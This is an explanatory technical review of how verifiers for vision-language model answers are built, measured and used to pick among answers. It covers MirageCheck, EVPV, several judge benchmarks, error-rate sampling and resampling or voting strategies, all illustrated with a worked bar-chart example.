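Jin and colleagues designed a procedure called MirageCheck to reduce false acceptance without training the model. It applies only to answers the verifier has already accepted. The same model first answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer, which produces a rival answer. MirageCheck then chooses between the two in three steps. Contrast turns the disagreement into a question about the image, Measure answers that question, and Bind matches the observation to one of the answers.

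Suppose the museum solver has fixed only its division, so it now answers 2, and the verifier accepts. When the verifier solves the problem itself, it reads the 2020 bar as 40 and gets 1.5. The check would then proceed like this:

| Step | What the model sees | What it doesn't see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | The question and the answers 2 and 1.5 | The chart | "What values do the 2019 and 2020 bars reach?" |
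| Measure | The chart and the new question | Both answers | "60 and 40" |
| Bind | "60 and 40" and the two answers in random order | Which answer was the solver's | 1.5 |

Bind's chosen answer isn't the solver's, so the system withdraws its acceptance. The rival answer doesn't count as a vote. If Measure had reported 60 and 30, Bind should have chosen 2, and the acceptance would have stood.

Hiding the answers during the Measure step is meant to keep the model from deferring to them. When Jin and colleagues showed the answers at that step, false acceptance rose by 3.0 points. Revealing during the Bind step which answer was the original raised it by 1.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

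Across the six models, MirageCheck lowered average false acceptance from 71.0% to 44.8%. (Another table in the paper implies an average of 39.5%.) The best competing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer, lowered false acceptance to 59.4%. The published averages imply that MirageCheck also raised false rejection from about 19% to 36%. In the earlier example of 100 questions with 60 correct answers, these changes would raise precision from 63% to 68% but reduce the number of accepted answers from 77 to 57.

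Some of that improvement could come from rejecting more answers, so Jin and colleagues ran controls on one of the datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 50%, and ordinary verification scored 56.4%. Randomly withdrawing as many acceptances as MirageCheck did scored 55.3%. Withdrawing acceptance whenever the model's second answer differed from its first scored 58.2%, and the full procedure scored 64.2%.

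MirageCheck takes a lot of computation, averaging 9.17 model requests per answer on two of the datasets. The steps described here account for only about half of these, so the tested version makes additional requests. In the earlier example, a direct answer took 10 units of computation and a check by the larger model took 6, so nine checks would take 54. Contrast and Bind may take less because they don't process the image, but the total would probably still be well above that of a direct answer.

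When the verifier is a larger model, the rival answer is that model's own direct answer. A team that already has this answer should test whether using it alone would be as accurate as running the rest of the procedure. MirageCheck makes the most sense when wrongly accepting an answer would have serious consequences and the larger model's own answers aren't reliable enough to use unchecked.

The remaining errors can come from any step. If the verifier also reads the 2020 bar as 30, its second answer will be 2 and Contrast will have no disagreement to use. Measure may misread the bar even after a good question, and Bind may choose the wrong answer from a correct observation. On the expert-level medical dataset, false acceptance fell from 76.1% to 42.2%, but balanced accuracy also fell slightly, from 52.0% to 51.8%, so the verifier had become stricter but no better at telling correct answers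 from incorrect ones. The procedure also doesn't revisit initial rejections, so a correct answer that the verifier rejects at the start stays rejected.

### A checklist of visual claims

Wang and colleagues introduced explicit visual premise verification, or EVPV, in *Grounding the Score*. It checks every visual claim the solver declares, without waiting for two answers to disagree. The solver writes down the visual fact behind each step, or marks the step as not depending on the image. A separate model with 7 billion parameters reads the image once and lists the facts it finds, with a confidence for each. A program then compares the two lists.

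For the solution that answers 2, the solver would declare that the 2019 bar is at 60 and the 2020 bar is at 30. Suppose the fact-reading model reads the 2019 bar as 60 with confidence 0.95 and the 2020 bar as 40 with confidence 0.90. The first claim matches the extracted value, so it scores 0.95. The second conflicts with it, so it scores 0.

EVPV combines these scores into a reliability, r, by taking their geometric mean, after adding 0.000001 to each so that a zero doesn't wipe out the result completely. Here r is about 0.001. The reliability determines a weight, w:

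w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

An r of 0.001 gives a weight w of about 0.007. A step verifier gives each step a reward between −1 and 1, and EVPV multiplies the rewards of all the image-based steps by w. If every step starts with a reward of 0.9, the rewards for the two chart readings fall to about 0.006, while the reward for the division stays at 0.9.

EVPV scores the whole solution by converting the rewards to a scale from 0 to 1 and taking their geometric mean. The score of the solution that answers 2 falls from 0.95 to 0.62. A correct solution, whose claims match with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, has a reliability of 0.92 and keeps a score of about 0.95, so the system would choose it.

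The matching rules can accept wrong claims and reject correct ones. A numerical claim matches if it differs from the extracted value by less than 15% of the claimed value. A solver that read the 2020 bar as 35 would be off by 14%, so its claim would pass even though its answer of 1.71 is wrong. A claim also scores 0 if the list of extracted facts doesn't cover it. If the fact-reading model had overlooked the 2019 bar, the correct solution would fall to 0.62 too.

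Wang and colleagues used EVPV with their own step verifier, a trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to choose among eight solutions from three InternVL2.5 solvers. The table compares it with VisualPRM, the 8-billion-parameter verifier from the previous section. It gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, followed by accuracy on the version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image.

| Solver size | One answer, average (%) | VisualPRM, average (%) | EVPV, average (%) | VisualPRM, image-only maths (%) | EVPV, image-only maths (%) |
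|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 36.7 | 45.1 | 46.4 | 35.8 | 29.5 |
| 26 billion | 41.1 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 39.1 | 32.5 |
| 38 billion | 48.5 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 46.7 | 47.7 |

EVPV had the higher average for all three solvers, but the margin was about a point for the two smaller ones. On the image-only problems, where checking the image should matter most, it did worse than VisualPRM with those two solvers. EVPV also changes the solver's instructions, because the solver has to write the checklist, so some of the difference may come from the solutions themselves. The table doesn't show how much a simple majority vote would have gained.

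The evidence on larger verifiers comes from VisualProcessBench, on which existing models judged individual steps with and without EVPV. EVPV raised the overall score of Qwen3-VL-235B from 58.5 to 65.5, Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 57.2 to 60.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.1 to 68.6.

These gains probably come from the extracted facts, which the judges also received in their prompts. The weighting can't explain them, because it multiplies each reward by a positive number and so never changes the sign, which determines the verdict. If the facts do explain the gains, even a very large verifier can benefit from the readings of a small specialized model.

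The quality of those readings is critical. Wang and colleagues' own verifier scored 67.5 with the extracted facts and 62.1 without them. When the researchers scrambled the facts, assigning values and relationships to the wrong objects, the score fell to 59.8. The verifier still needed the image, scoring only 54.9 with the facts alone.

EVPV needs to read each image only once and can reuse that reading for every step and every candidate solution, so it is much better suited than MirageCheck to checking many solutions to the same question. Most of the effort goes into training. Wang and colleagues trained the fact-reading model on 26,454 examples, using facts that Qwen3-VL-235B had written with access to the correct solutions. The examples came from geometry and table problems, so a team working with bar charts would probably need to collect its own.

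The checklist also depends on the solver correctly marking which steps rely on the image. If the solver marks "the 2020 bar is at 30" as a step that doesn't, EVPV won't check it. Because the reliability applies to the whole solution, one misread bar also lowers the reward for the bar that the solver read correctly. The system can then rank the solution lower, but the weighted rewards don't show which reading was wrong.

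For simple charts, a larger VLM could itself read the value of every bar before seeing the solver's trace. A program would then compare the two sets of values to identify any bars in dispute, using a tolerance based on the spacing of the gridlines instead of a fixed 15%. The VLM would read those bars again from enlarged crops. No one has tested this exact combination.

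## Measuring a verifier's errors

A verifier can have high accuracy without catching any mistakes. Suppose a solver answers 90 of 100 chart questions correctly. A verifier that accepts every answer judges 90 of them correctly. The verifier from the earlier example, with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%, accepts 81 of the correct answers and rejects 7 of the wrong ones, so it judges only 88 correctly.

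A verifier that accepts every answer gets a high accuracy score if most answers in the test set are right. On a balanced test set, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it scores only 50%. But even on a balanced set, accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a verifier makes. A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones scores 80%, and so does one that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. The two error rates therefore need to be reported separately.

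A verifier's precision also depends on how often the solver is right. A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones has a precision of 75% on a balanced set. Its precision rises to 82% if the solver is right 60% of the time, and to 96% if the solver is right 90% of the time. A team should measure the two error rates on the balanced set and then calculate precision from the solver's real accuracy.

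### Collecting and labeling the answers

The test answers should come from the solver that the verifier will check, using questions from the intended task and images at the resolution the finished system will use. The labels must come from a source other than the candidate verifiers or closely related models. If a model from the same family labels the answers, it may misread the same bars in a chart as the verifier, and the shared mistake will count as a correct verdict. For charts, the underlying data gives the right values without anyone having to read the image.

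An answer key is enough to label final answers, but people have to read the reasoning to label it, because a solver can misread two bars in a chart and still give the correct answer. For VisualProcessBench, Wang and colleagues had annotators label the reasoning using the image, the question, the correct answer and each step of the solution. The researchers then reviewed about 10% of each batch of roughly 300 solutions and sent back any batch in which they found errors. The annotation cost roughly 50 cents per solution. Annotators could skip questions they didn't understand, which probably made the benchmark somewhat easier.

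Even a few bad labels can distort the result. Suppose 5% of the answers labeled wrong are actually right, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. If its actual false acceptance rate is 30%, the measured rate will be 33%. The "wrong" answers that every candidate verifier accepts are worth rechecking, because some of them will be errors in the key.

If the verifier returns a score instead of a verdict, the team also has to choose a cutoff for acceptance. It should choose the cutoff using answers outside the test set, because tuning it on the test set will make the verifier look better than it is.

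### How many wrong answers to label

Only wrong answers give information about false acceptance. The number needed to estimate a rate f to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / e²

Estimating a rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 wrong answers (3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025). Halving the margin would take four times as many.

A solver that is right 60% of the time has to answer about 800 questions to produce 320 wrong answers, and one that is right 90% of the time has to answer about 3,200. The team can keep all the wrong answers and draw an equal number of correct ones at random. With 320 correct answers, the team can estimate a false rejection rate of 10% to within about 3 points.

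The formula assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent, so each answer should come from a different question. Suppose the team instead collects four wrong answers to each of 80 questions, and the verifier's mistakes on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 320 answers then give only as much information as 128 independent ones.

### Splitting the results

An overall false acceptance rate can hide a serious weakness on one type of error. If half of the solver's errors are misread images and half are faulty logic, a rate of 30% could mean that the verifier accepts 50% of the misreadings and 10% of the logical errors. Whoever labels the wrong answers should record the type of error. Solutions with both types, like the museum solver's first attempt, belong in a separate group, because the verifier can reject them for their logic alone, without looking at the chart.

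To split the results by difficulty, the team can run the solver several times on each question and group the questions by how often it answers correctly. Smaller groups give rougher estimates. With 80 wrong answers in a group, an error rate of 30% has a margin of error of 10 points. A team that cares mainly about misread charts should therefore collect extra examples of them.

### Repeating the test when the solver changes

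A new solver can change the false acceptance rate even if the verifier stays the same. In the example above, if misreadings made up 80% of the new solver's errors instead of 50%, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 42%. Errors of each type may also be harder to spot, especially if the new solver is stronger than the old one, as in the text-only tests by Zhou and colleagues.

Verifiers that estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer have an additional problem, because that chance depends on which model finishes the solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem on image questions. When a weak solver, InternVL2.5-2B, finished the solutions, the paper's verifier gave estimates that were too high on average, and the excess was larger on a benchmark outside the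 verifier's training data.

Qiao and colleagues split a verifier's error into the part caused by imperfect training and the part caused by a change of solver. Suppose the verifier predicts an 80% chance of success, the solver used to create its training labels succeeds 75% of the time, and the new solver succeeds 50% of the time. Of the 30-point error, 5 points come from imperfect training and 25 from the change of solver. More training data from the old solver could remove only the 5 points.

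A verifier that judges whether a bar reaches 30 is less exposed to this problem, because the truth of the claim doesn't depend on the solver. If a verifier predicts success, the test should also compare its scores with actual outcomes. About 80% of the partial solutions it scores near 0.8 should lead to correct answers. Qiao and colleagues reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success from 0.257 to 0.186 across four benchmarks by giving more weight to the lower of several predictions and to the more reliable ones.

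### Finding wrong steps in VisualProcessBench

Public benchmarks can narrow the list of candidates before a team runs its own test. VisualProcessBench most closely matches the task of checking a reasoning trace. It has 2,866 solutions, written by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to image questions that are mostly in maths. Of the 26,950 labeled steps, 16,585 are correct, 7,691 are wrong, and the rest are neutral and don't count toward the score. The verifier has to find every wrong step instead of stopping at the first, because newer solvers sometimes make a mistake and then correct it.

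The benchmark scores verifiers with F1. For wrong steps, F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are wrong with the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags, and it is low if either share is low. The overall score is the average of this F1 and the F1 for correct steps. A verifier that accepts every step would be right 68% of the time but would score only about 41 out of 100. Random guessing scores about 48, slightly below the 50 that the benchmark's tables give as chance.

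*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compiled results in which most general-purpose models with about 7 billion parameters did no better than chance. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 44.4, InternVL2.5-8B 48.0 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 51.0. Greater size helped some model families more than others. InternVL2.5-78B scored only 52.6, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 60.5.

Athena-PRM, a specially trained verifier with 7 billion parameters, scored 65.9, against 62.0 for VisualPRM. Athena-PRM led on three of the benchmark's five sources of questions but was slightly behind on the other two, MathVision and MathVerse, which supply 61% of the solutions. Which verifier is better could therefore depend on the questions a team wants to check.

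Gemini 2.5 Pro later scored 67.1 in *Grounding the Score*, slightly more than Athena-PRM. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model released in late 2026 can do. The solutions they checked are also old, and a verifier that finds GPT-4o's mistakes may miss those of a stronger solver.

### Planted and natural errors in M-JudgeBench

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced M-JudgeBench, which has 3,712 pairs of answers to image questions. The judge has to pick the better answer in each pair, so guessing scores 50%. In some pairs, the same model wrote both a right answer and a wrong one. In others, both final answers are right, but one explanation contains an error that the researchers had a model insert. The table gives accuracy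 on four of the ten subtasks.

| Judge | Natural errors, short answers by the same model (%) | Planted visual errors (%) | Planted logical errors (%) | Bare correct answer against a wrong explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 56.8 | 96.8 | 97.5 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7 | 90.3 | 95.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 4.4 |

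GPT-5 found nearly all the planted errors but did little better than guessing on the natural ones. The planted errors were also in easier questions, which several models had answered correctly, so the gap doesn't come only from how the errors arose. Still, a team that tests its verifier only on planted errors could greatly overestimate how well it finds errors.

The last column shows how strongly a written explanation can sway a judge. In these pairs, the right answer is a short statement such as "Final Answer: X", and the wrong one comes with a full chain of reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right answer less than 3% of the time. The questions are very hard. None of the models that wrote the answers had produced a correct explanation for them, so the judges often couldn't solve them either, but a judge that guessed would still have been right half the time.

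This subtask also lowers the overall scores, which are 64.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56.6% for GPT-5 and 50.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The published percentages imply that about 960 of the pairs compare a bare answer with an explanation. Without those pairs, the three scores would be about 79%, 69% and 68%, and GPT-5 would be barely ahead of a model with 8 billion parameters.

The effect of length varies between judges. GPT-4.1 chose the right answer 79% of the time when it had the longer explanation, but only 34% of the time when it had the shorter one. Qwen3-VL-4B showed the opposite pattern, choosing the right answer 40% of the time when its explanation was longer and 77% when it was shorter. A test set in which right answers tend to have longer explanations would therefore favor GPT-4.1. A team can check for this by comparing the lengths of the explanations for right and wrong answers.

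### Ranking answers, accepting them and explaining errors

The best-known benchmarks for judges also use pairs. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, covering safety and general preferences as well as correctness and reasoning. The best models at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with the labels 72% of the time.

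Multimodal RewardBench 2, the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, also covers tasks such as image editing. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that the strongest model scores 75 to 80% on it, while people score more than 90%. The two benchmarks differ too much for the model's higher score on the newer one to show how much judges have improved.

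Ranking two answers is a different task from accepting or rejecting one. Suppose a verifier gives the museum answer of 1.5 a score of 0.9 and the wrong answer of 2 a score of 0.8. The ranking is correct, but a system that accepts any score above 0.5 will accept both answers. A verifier that did this on every question would score 100% on a preference benchmark and have a false acceptance rate of 100%.

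Training a judge to assess single items can make it worse at comparing two. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to give verdicts on single images, including whether an image was safe. Training it to imitate labeled verdicts raised its F1 on the single-image safety test from 72.8 to 89.5, but lowered its score from 73.1 to 49.4 when it had to choose the safer of two images. A version trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering improved on both tests, to 85.2 and 82.2. These judges assessed images rather than another model's reasoning, but the result suggests that a verifier's score in one format may not predict its performance in the other.

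MM-CRITIC tests both skills, along with the quality of written feedback, on responses to more than 500 kinds of image task. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MM-CRITIC*, found that the ranking of models depended on the skill:

| Model | Accept-or-reject accuracy (%) | Choosing a high-quality response over a low-quality one (%) | Feedback for correcting an answer (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
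| o4-mini | 90.0 | 83.1 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 | 93.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.4 | 69.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.8 | 82.1 | 3.0 |

Larger models usually gave more accurate verdicts. Within the Gemma 3 family, accuracy rose from 54.6% with 4 billion parameters to 78.3% with 27 billion. The most accurate model, o4-mini, didn't write the best feedback. Llama 4 Maverick was better than Qwen2.5-VL-72B at choosing between responses, but worse at judging a single response and much worse at writing feedback.

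The accuracy figures are simple averages over Zeng and colleagues' 4,471 samples, so they don't show how many wrong responses each model accepted. GPT-4o also supplied the correctness labels, though it could see reference answers.

The feedback scores need even more caution. GPT-4.1 graded each critique against one that GPT-4o had written, and it tended to give longer critiques higher scores. This preference for length probably helps explain why Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 8.2 on general critiques and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B only 6.9. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a solver's next answer improves after it receives the feedback. VISCO, a benchmark for critique and correction, comes closer to testing that.

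### Testing whether the verdict depends on the image

None of these scores measures how much a verifier relies on the image. One way to test this is to change the image and see whether the verdict changes. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) did this with 26 judges and 1,804 samples. Each judge scored a response from 1 to 10, then scored it again after one of nine changes to the input. Some changes, such as replacing the image with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture, should lower the score. Others, such as small visual changes that preserve the meaning, should not change it.

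For changes that should lower the score, the benchmark measures the drop as a share of the largest possible drop. A fall from 9 to 7 counts as 0.25, because the score could have fallen by eight points. The average was only 0.29 with a black image and 0.52 with an unrelated one, but the judges varied widely:

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 |
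| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The larger Qwen model was less sensitive to the image than the smaller one. Instructions to inspect the question, image and response separately before scoring helped some judges, raising the average result over all nine changes from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini. All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models still need testing.

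Noticing a missing image is much easier than noticing a misread bar. A more demanding test makes a small edit to the image that changes whether the solver's claim is true. In the museum example, the trace puts the 2020 bar at 30, but the bar reaches 40. The tester lowers the bar to 30 and leaves the trace unchanged, so a verifier that rejected the claim should now accept it.

Khanbayov and Kurban show that a verifier may give the same verdict after a chart is edited because it read the original bar correctly but failed to see the edit. They call this the perceptibility confound. An unchanged verdict therefore doesn't establish that the verifier ignored the chart. The image pairs that Cakiroglu and colleagues built are an extreme case, because resizing makes the two versions identical before they reach the model.

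A second measurement, on the unedited chart, helps to separate the two explanations. The tester gives the verifier a correct trace and a copy with one false visual claim, and counts how often it scores the correct one higher. The previous section's test of Perception-Judge used the same kind of comparison. If the wording doesn't reveal which trace is correct, a verifier that ignores the image can succeed at most half the time on average. A rate clearly above half then shows the verifier uses the image, even if its verdicts don't change to match the edits.

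Suppose a verifier prefers the correct trace on 85 of 100 original charts. Its verdict changes on 60 charts when the tester edits them, and on 5 when the tester only saves them in a different format. The usual score for the edit test is the difference between these two rates of change, 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Under Khanbayov and Kurban's fairly strong assumptions, the verifier reads 85% of the original charts and 60% of the edited charts correctly, so its reading accuracy falls by 25 percentage points after the edit. One of these assumptions is that the verdict depends only on whether the verifier's reading matches the claim.

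They applied both measurements to nine judges on four datasets. The detection rate was at least as high as the edit score in 35 of the 36 judge-dataset combinations. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge registered only about 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read. In six combinations, the edit score was below 0.20, low enough to suggest that the judge ignores the image, but the detection rate was above 0.50. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest judge, had the highest average edit score (0.70) and detection rate (0.87).

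In the most striking of the six cases, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false claim on one dataset but had an edit score of zero. This case is weaker than it looks, because the dataset has only 22 examples and the judge's average detection rate over all four datasets was 0.48, no better than ignoring the image. The edits also changed the judge's scores on that dataset, though not enough to cross the threshold between rejection and acceptance, so testers should record the scores as well as the verdicts.

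It is also unclear whether the size of an edit explains why judges miss it. Khanbayov and Kurban moved a bar by varying distances, and larger moves didn't reliably make judges change their verdicts more often.

Neither the edit score nor the detection rate predicted how often a judge would choose an answer with a visual error from a set of candidates. On chart questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 11% of the time, the lowest rate among the judges compared, despite an average edit score of 0.20 and a detection rate of 0.50. VisualPRM did much better on both, at 0.57 and 0.85, but chose such an answer 42% of the time. The two image tests can help explain a verifier's mistakes, but a team still has to count those mistakes on its own solver's answers.

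## Using verdicts to choose among answers

Once a team has measured a verifier's two error rates, it can estimate how much the verdicts will improve the final answers. The estimate must also account for differences between questions, because accepted answers are least reliable on the questions the solver usually gets wrong.

### Four ways to select an answer

Filtering is the simplest method. The solver answers once, and the system returns the answer only if the verifier accepts it. In resampling, the system asks for a new answer after each rejection, usually up to some limit. Best-of-N draws a fixed number of answers and returns the one the verifier scores highest. A weighted vote adds up the verifier's scores for matching answers and returns the answer with the highest total.

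These methods can disagree. Suppose the solver attempts the museum question five times:

| Answer | Verifier's scores | Votes | Highest score | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (correct) | 0.9, 0.6 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.63 |

A majority vote and a weighted vote both return 2, while best-of-N returns 1.5. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) describes another option, averaging the scores for each answer, which also returns 1.5. But an average ignores how often the solver gave each answer, and a single overrated wrong answer can make best-of-N fail.

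### Precision as a ceiling

If all questions are equally hard and the system resamples until the verifier accepts an answer, its accuracy equals the verifier's precision. Let p be the solver's accuracy. The verifier accepts a share 1 − g of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Of all the solver's answers, p(1 − g) are therefore correct and accepted, and (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted, so:

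precision = p(1 − g) / [p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f]

For the earlier 100 chart questions, with p at 0.60, g at 0.10 and f at 0.30, this gives a precision of 81.8%, a verifier gain of 21.8 percentage points. If f is instead 0.71, as Jin and colleagues measured, precision falls to 65.5% and the gain to 5.5 points.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is correct are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The verifier multiplies them by (1 − g)/f, which is 3 here, so the odds for an accepted answer are 4.5. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a multiplier of 1, so resampling with it doesn't improve the odds, however many times it is repeated.

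With a limited number of attempts, the system falls short of the ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the share of questions answered correctly when the system returns nothing after N rejections:

success = precision × [1 − (1 − a)^N]

Here a is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, which is 0.66 in the example. The success rate is 54% with one attempt, 72% with two and 79% with three. With one attempt, it is below the solver's own 60% because the verifier rejects some correct answers and there is no other attempt to use instead.

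Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With one attempt per problem, using a model to filter out code changes it judged wrong lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar also fitted a planning method to a labeled sample. It selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one from four. The verifier can be stricter when more attempts are available because a false rejection only leads to another try. Filtering a single answer still makes sense when a wrong answer is worse than none.

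### Testing verifier gain

A team can calculate verifier gain after one round of checks, without running the complete system. Lu and colleagues tested whether the calculated gain predicts the improvement from actual resampling. They used each of 12 text-only models as both a solver and a verifier, which made 144 pairs. The solver had up to ten attempts at each problem, and the system kept the last attempt if the verifier rejected them all.

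Pairs with a larger predicted gain generally improved more, and the prediction was better with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain can therefore be used to compare candidate verifiers with little compute. A strong correlation shows only that verifier gain ranks the pairs well, and the predicted improvement could still be too large for all of them.

The gains also depended on the task, and were larger in maths and logic puzzles than on knowledge questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it. Reading a value from a chart is probably more like the knowledge questions, since the verifier has to repeat the solver's work.

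### Why an average hides hard questions

Suppose the solver is right 90% of the time on half of the chart questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 60%, and with the same error rates, one round of checks still gives a precision of 81.8%. But unlimited resampling gives:

- 0.81/0.84, or 96.4%, on the easier half
- 0.27/0.48, or 56.3%, on the harder half

When resampling continues until the harder questions also have accepted answers, the mean is 76.3%, a real gain of 16.3 points. A single round overstates the gain at 21.8 points because the verifier accepts more answers to the easier questions, which therefore count for more in the average.

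For 1,000 such questions, the expected results are:

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | All attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 120 | 340 |
| 2 | 675 | 177 | 148 |
| 3 | 722 | 206 | 72 |
| Unlimited | 763 | 237 | 0 |

The second attempt adds 135 correct answers and 57 wrong ones. The attempts after the third together add only 41 correct answers and 31 wrong ones, because almost all the remaining questions are hard.

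On a question that the solver gets right 1% of the time, 97% of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. Such questions can be common. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B solved maths problems 27% of the time on average, but it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. As a result, ten attempts produced at least one correct answer to 61% of the problems, compared with the 96% expected if all the problems had been equally hard.

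A verifier's error rates on both correct and wrong answers can also vary with question difficulty, as they did on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Iyengar used average rates, the formula predicted that judging each answer nine times instead of once would add 10.0 points, with 64 attempts per question. The actual improvement was 4.8 points.

### The limits of resampling in code

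Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more attempts can't compensate for false acceptances, because each new attempt can produce another wrong answer that passes the check. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than a weak model's precision after verification, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes.

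Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each task's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set to determine whether a program was really correct. Among the programs that passed the ordinary tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling.

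Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite pattern. On HumanEval, the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both patterns can hold because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program, then precision is 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

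When a verifier returns a score, setting a separate threshold for each solver can remove the difference in how often it accepts their wrong answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 verifiers that scored maths solutions accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two solvers. Only 9 did after Iyengar set each solver's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best number of attempts when a wrong program does harm. They counted each correct program as 1 point, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and subtracted nothing for computation. The best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4 points, it was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, and with a large enough penalty, it was zero.

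For the 1,000 chart questions in the table, the best number of attempts depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 2 points for each wrong answer, one attempt scores 300 points, two score 321 and three score 310, so the system should stop after two. With a penalty of 4, it should stop after one.

The ceiling applies to images too, since it requires only that the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. The figure of ten is less likely to hold for images. These experiments used human-written tests as verifiers, and the researchers assumed that the tests never rejected a correct program. Even in code, precision fell quickly with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models. Many more attempts could be worthwhile for the Code Llama models when the penalty was low.

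### Combining verdicts with votes

The ceiling applies when the system returns a single accepted answer without comparing it with others. Voting among several accepted answers can do better. Suppose the solver answers the museum question correctly in 30% of attempts, incorrectly answers 2 in 45%, and gives various other answers in the remaining 25%. A plain majority vote over many attempts will return 2.

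With f at 0.30 and g at 0.10, an accepted answer chosen at random is correct 56% of the time. But 27% of all attempts are accepted answers of 1.5 and only 13.5% are accepted answers of 2, so a vote among many accepted answers will almost always return 1.5.

Voting among accepted answers works only if the verifier doesn't tend to accept the solver's most common mistake. If the verifier also misreads the 2020 bar and accepts the answer 2 in 70% of cases, accepted answers of 2 make up 31.5% of all attempts and win the vote. This is another reason to choose a verifier from a different model family.

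Adding more verifiers doesn't always help, because they can share mistakes. Iyengar studied eight text-only judges on maths problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of them. Replacing one judgment with a majority of nine changed the final success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On the GPQA science questions, the extra judgments reduced false acceptance by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of attempts.

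Best-of-N depends on how reliable the highest scores are. As N grows, the winner increasingly comes from the top of the score range, where a verifier may be more or less accurate than it is on average. In the same study, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several verifiers was 86 to 93% accurate on maths, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judgments. On GPQA, it was about 43% accurate, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judgment.

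### Comparing a verifier with a vote at equal cost

A verifier helps most when most of the solver's answers are wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) makes this point about text-only maths. When most answers were right, voting was almost perfect and the verifier added nothing.

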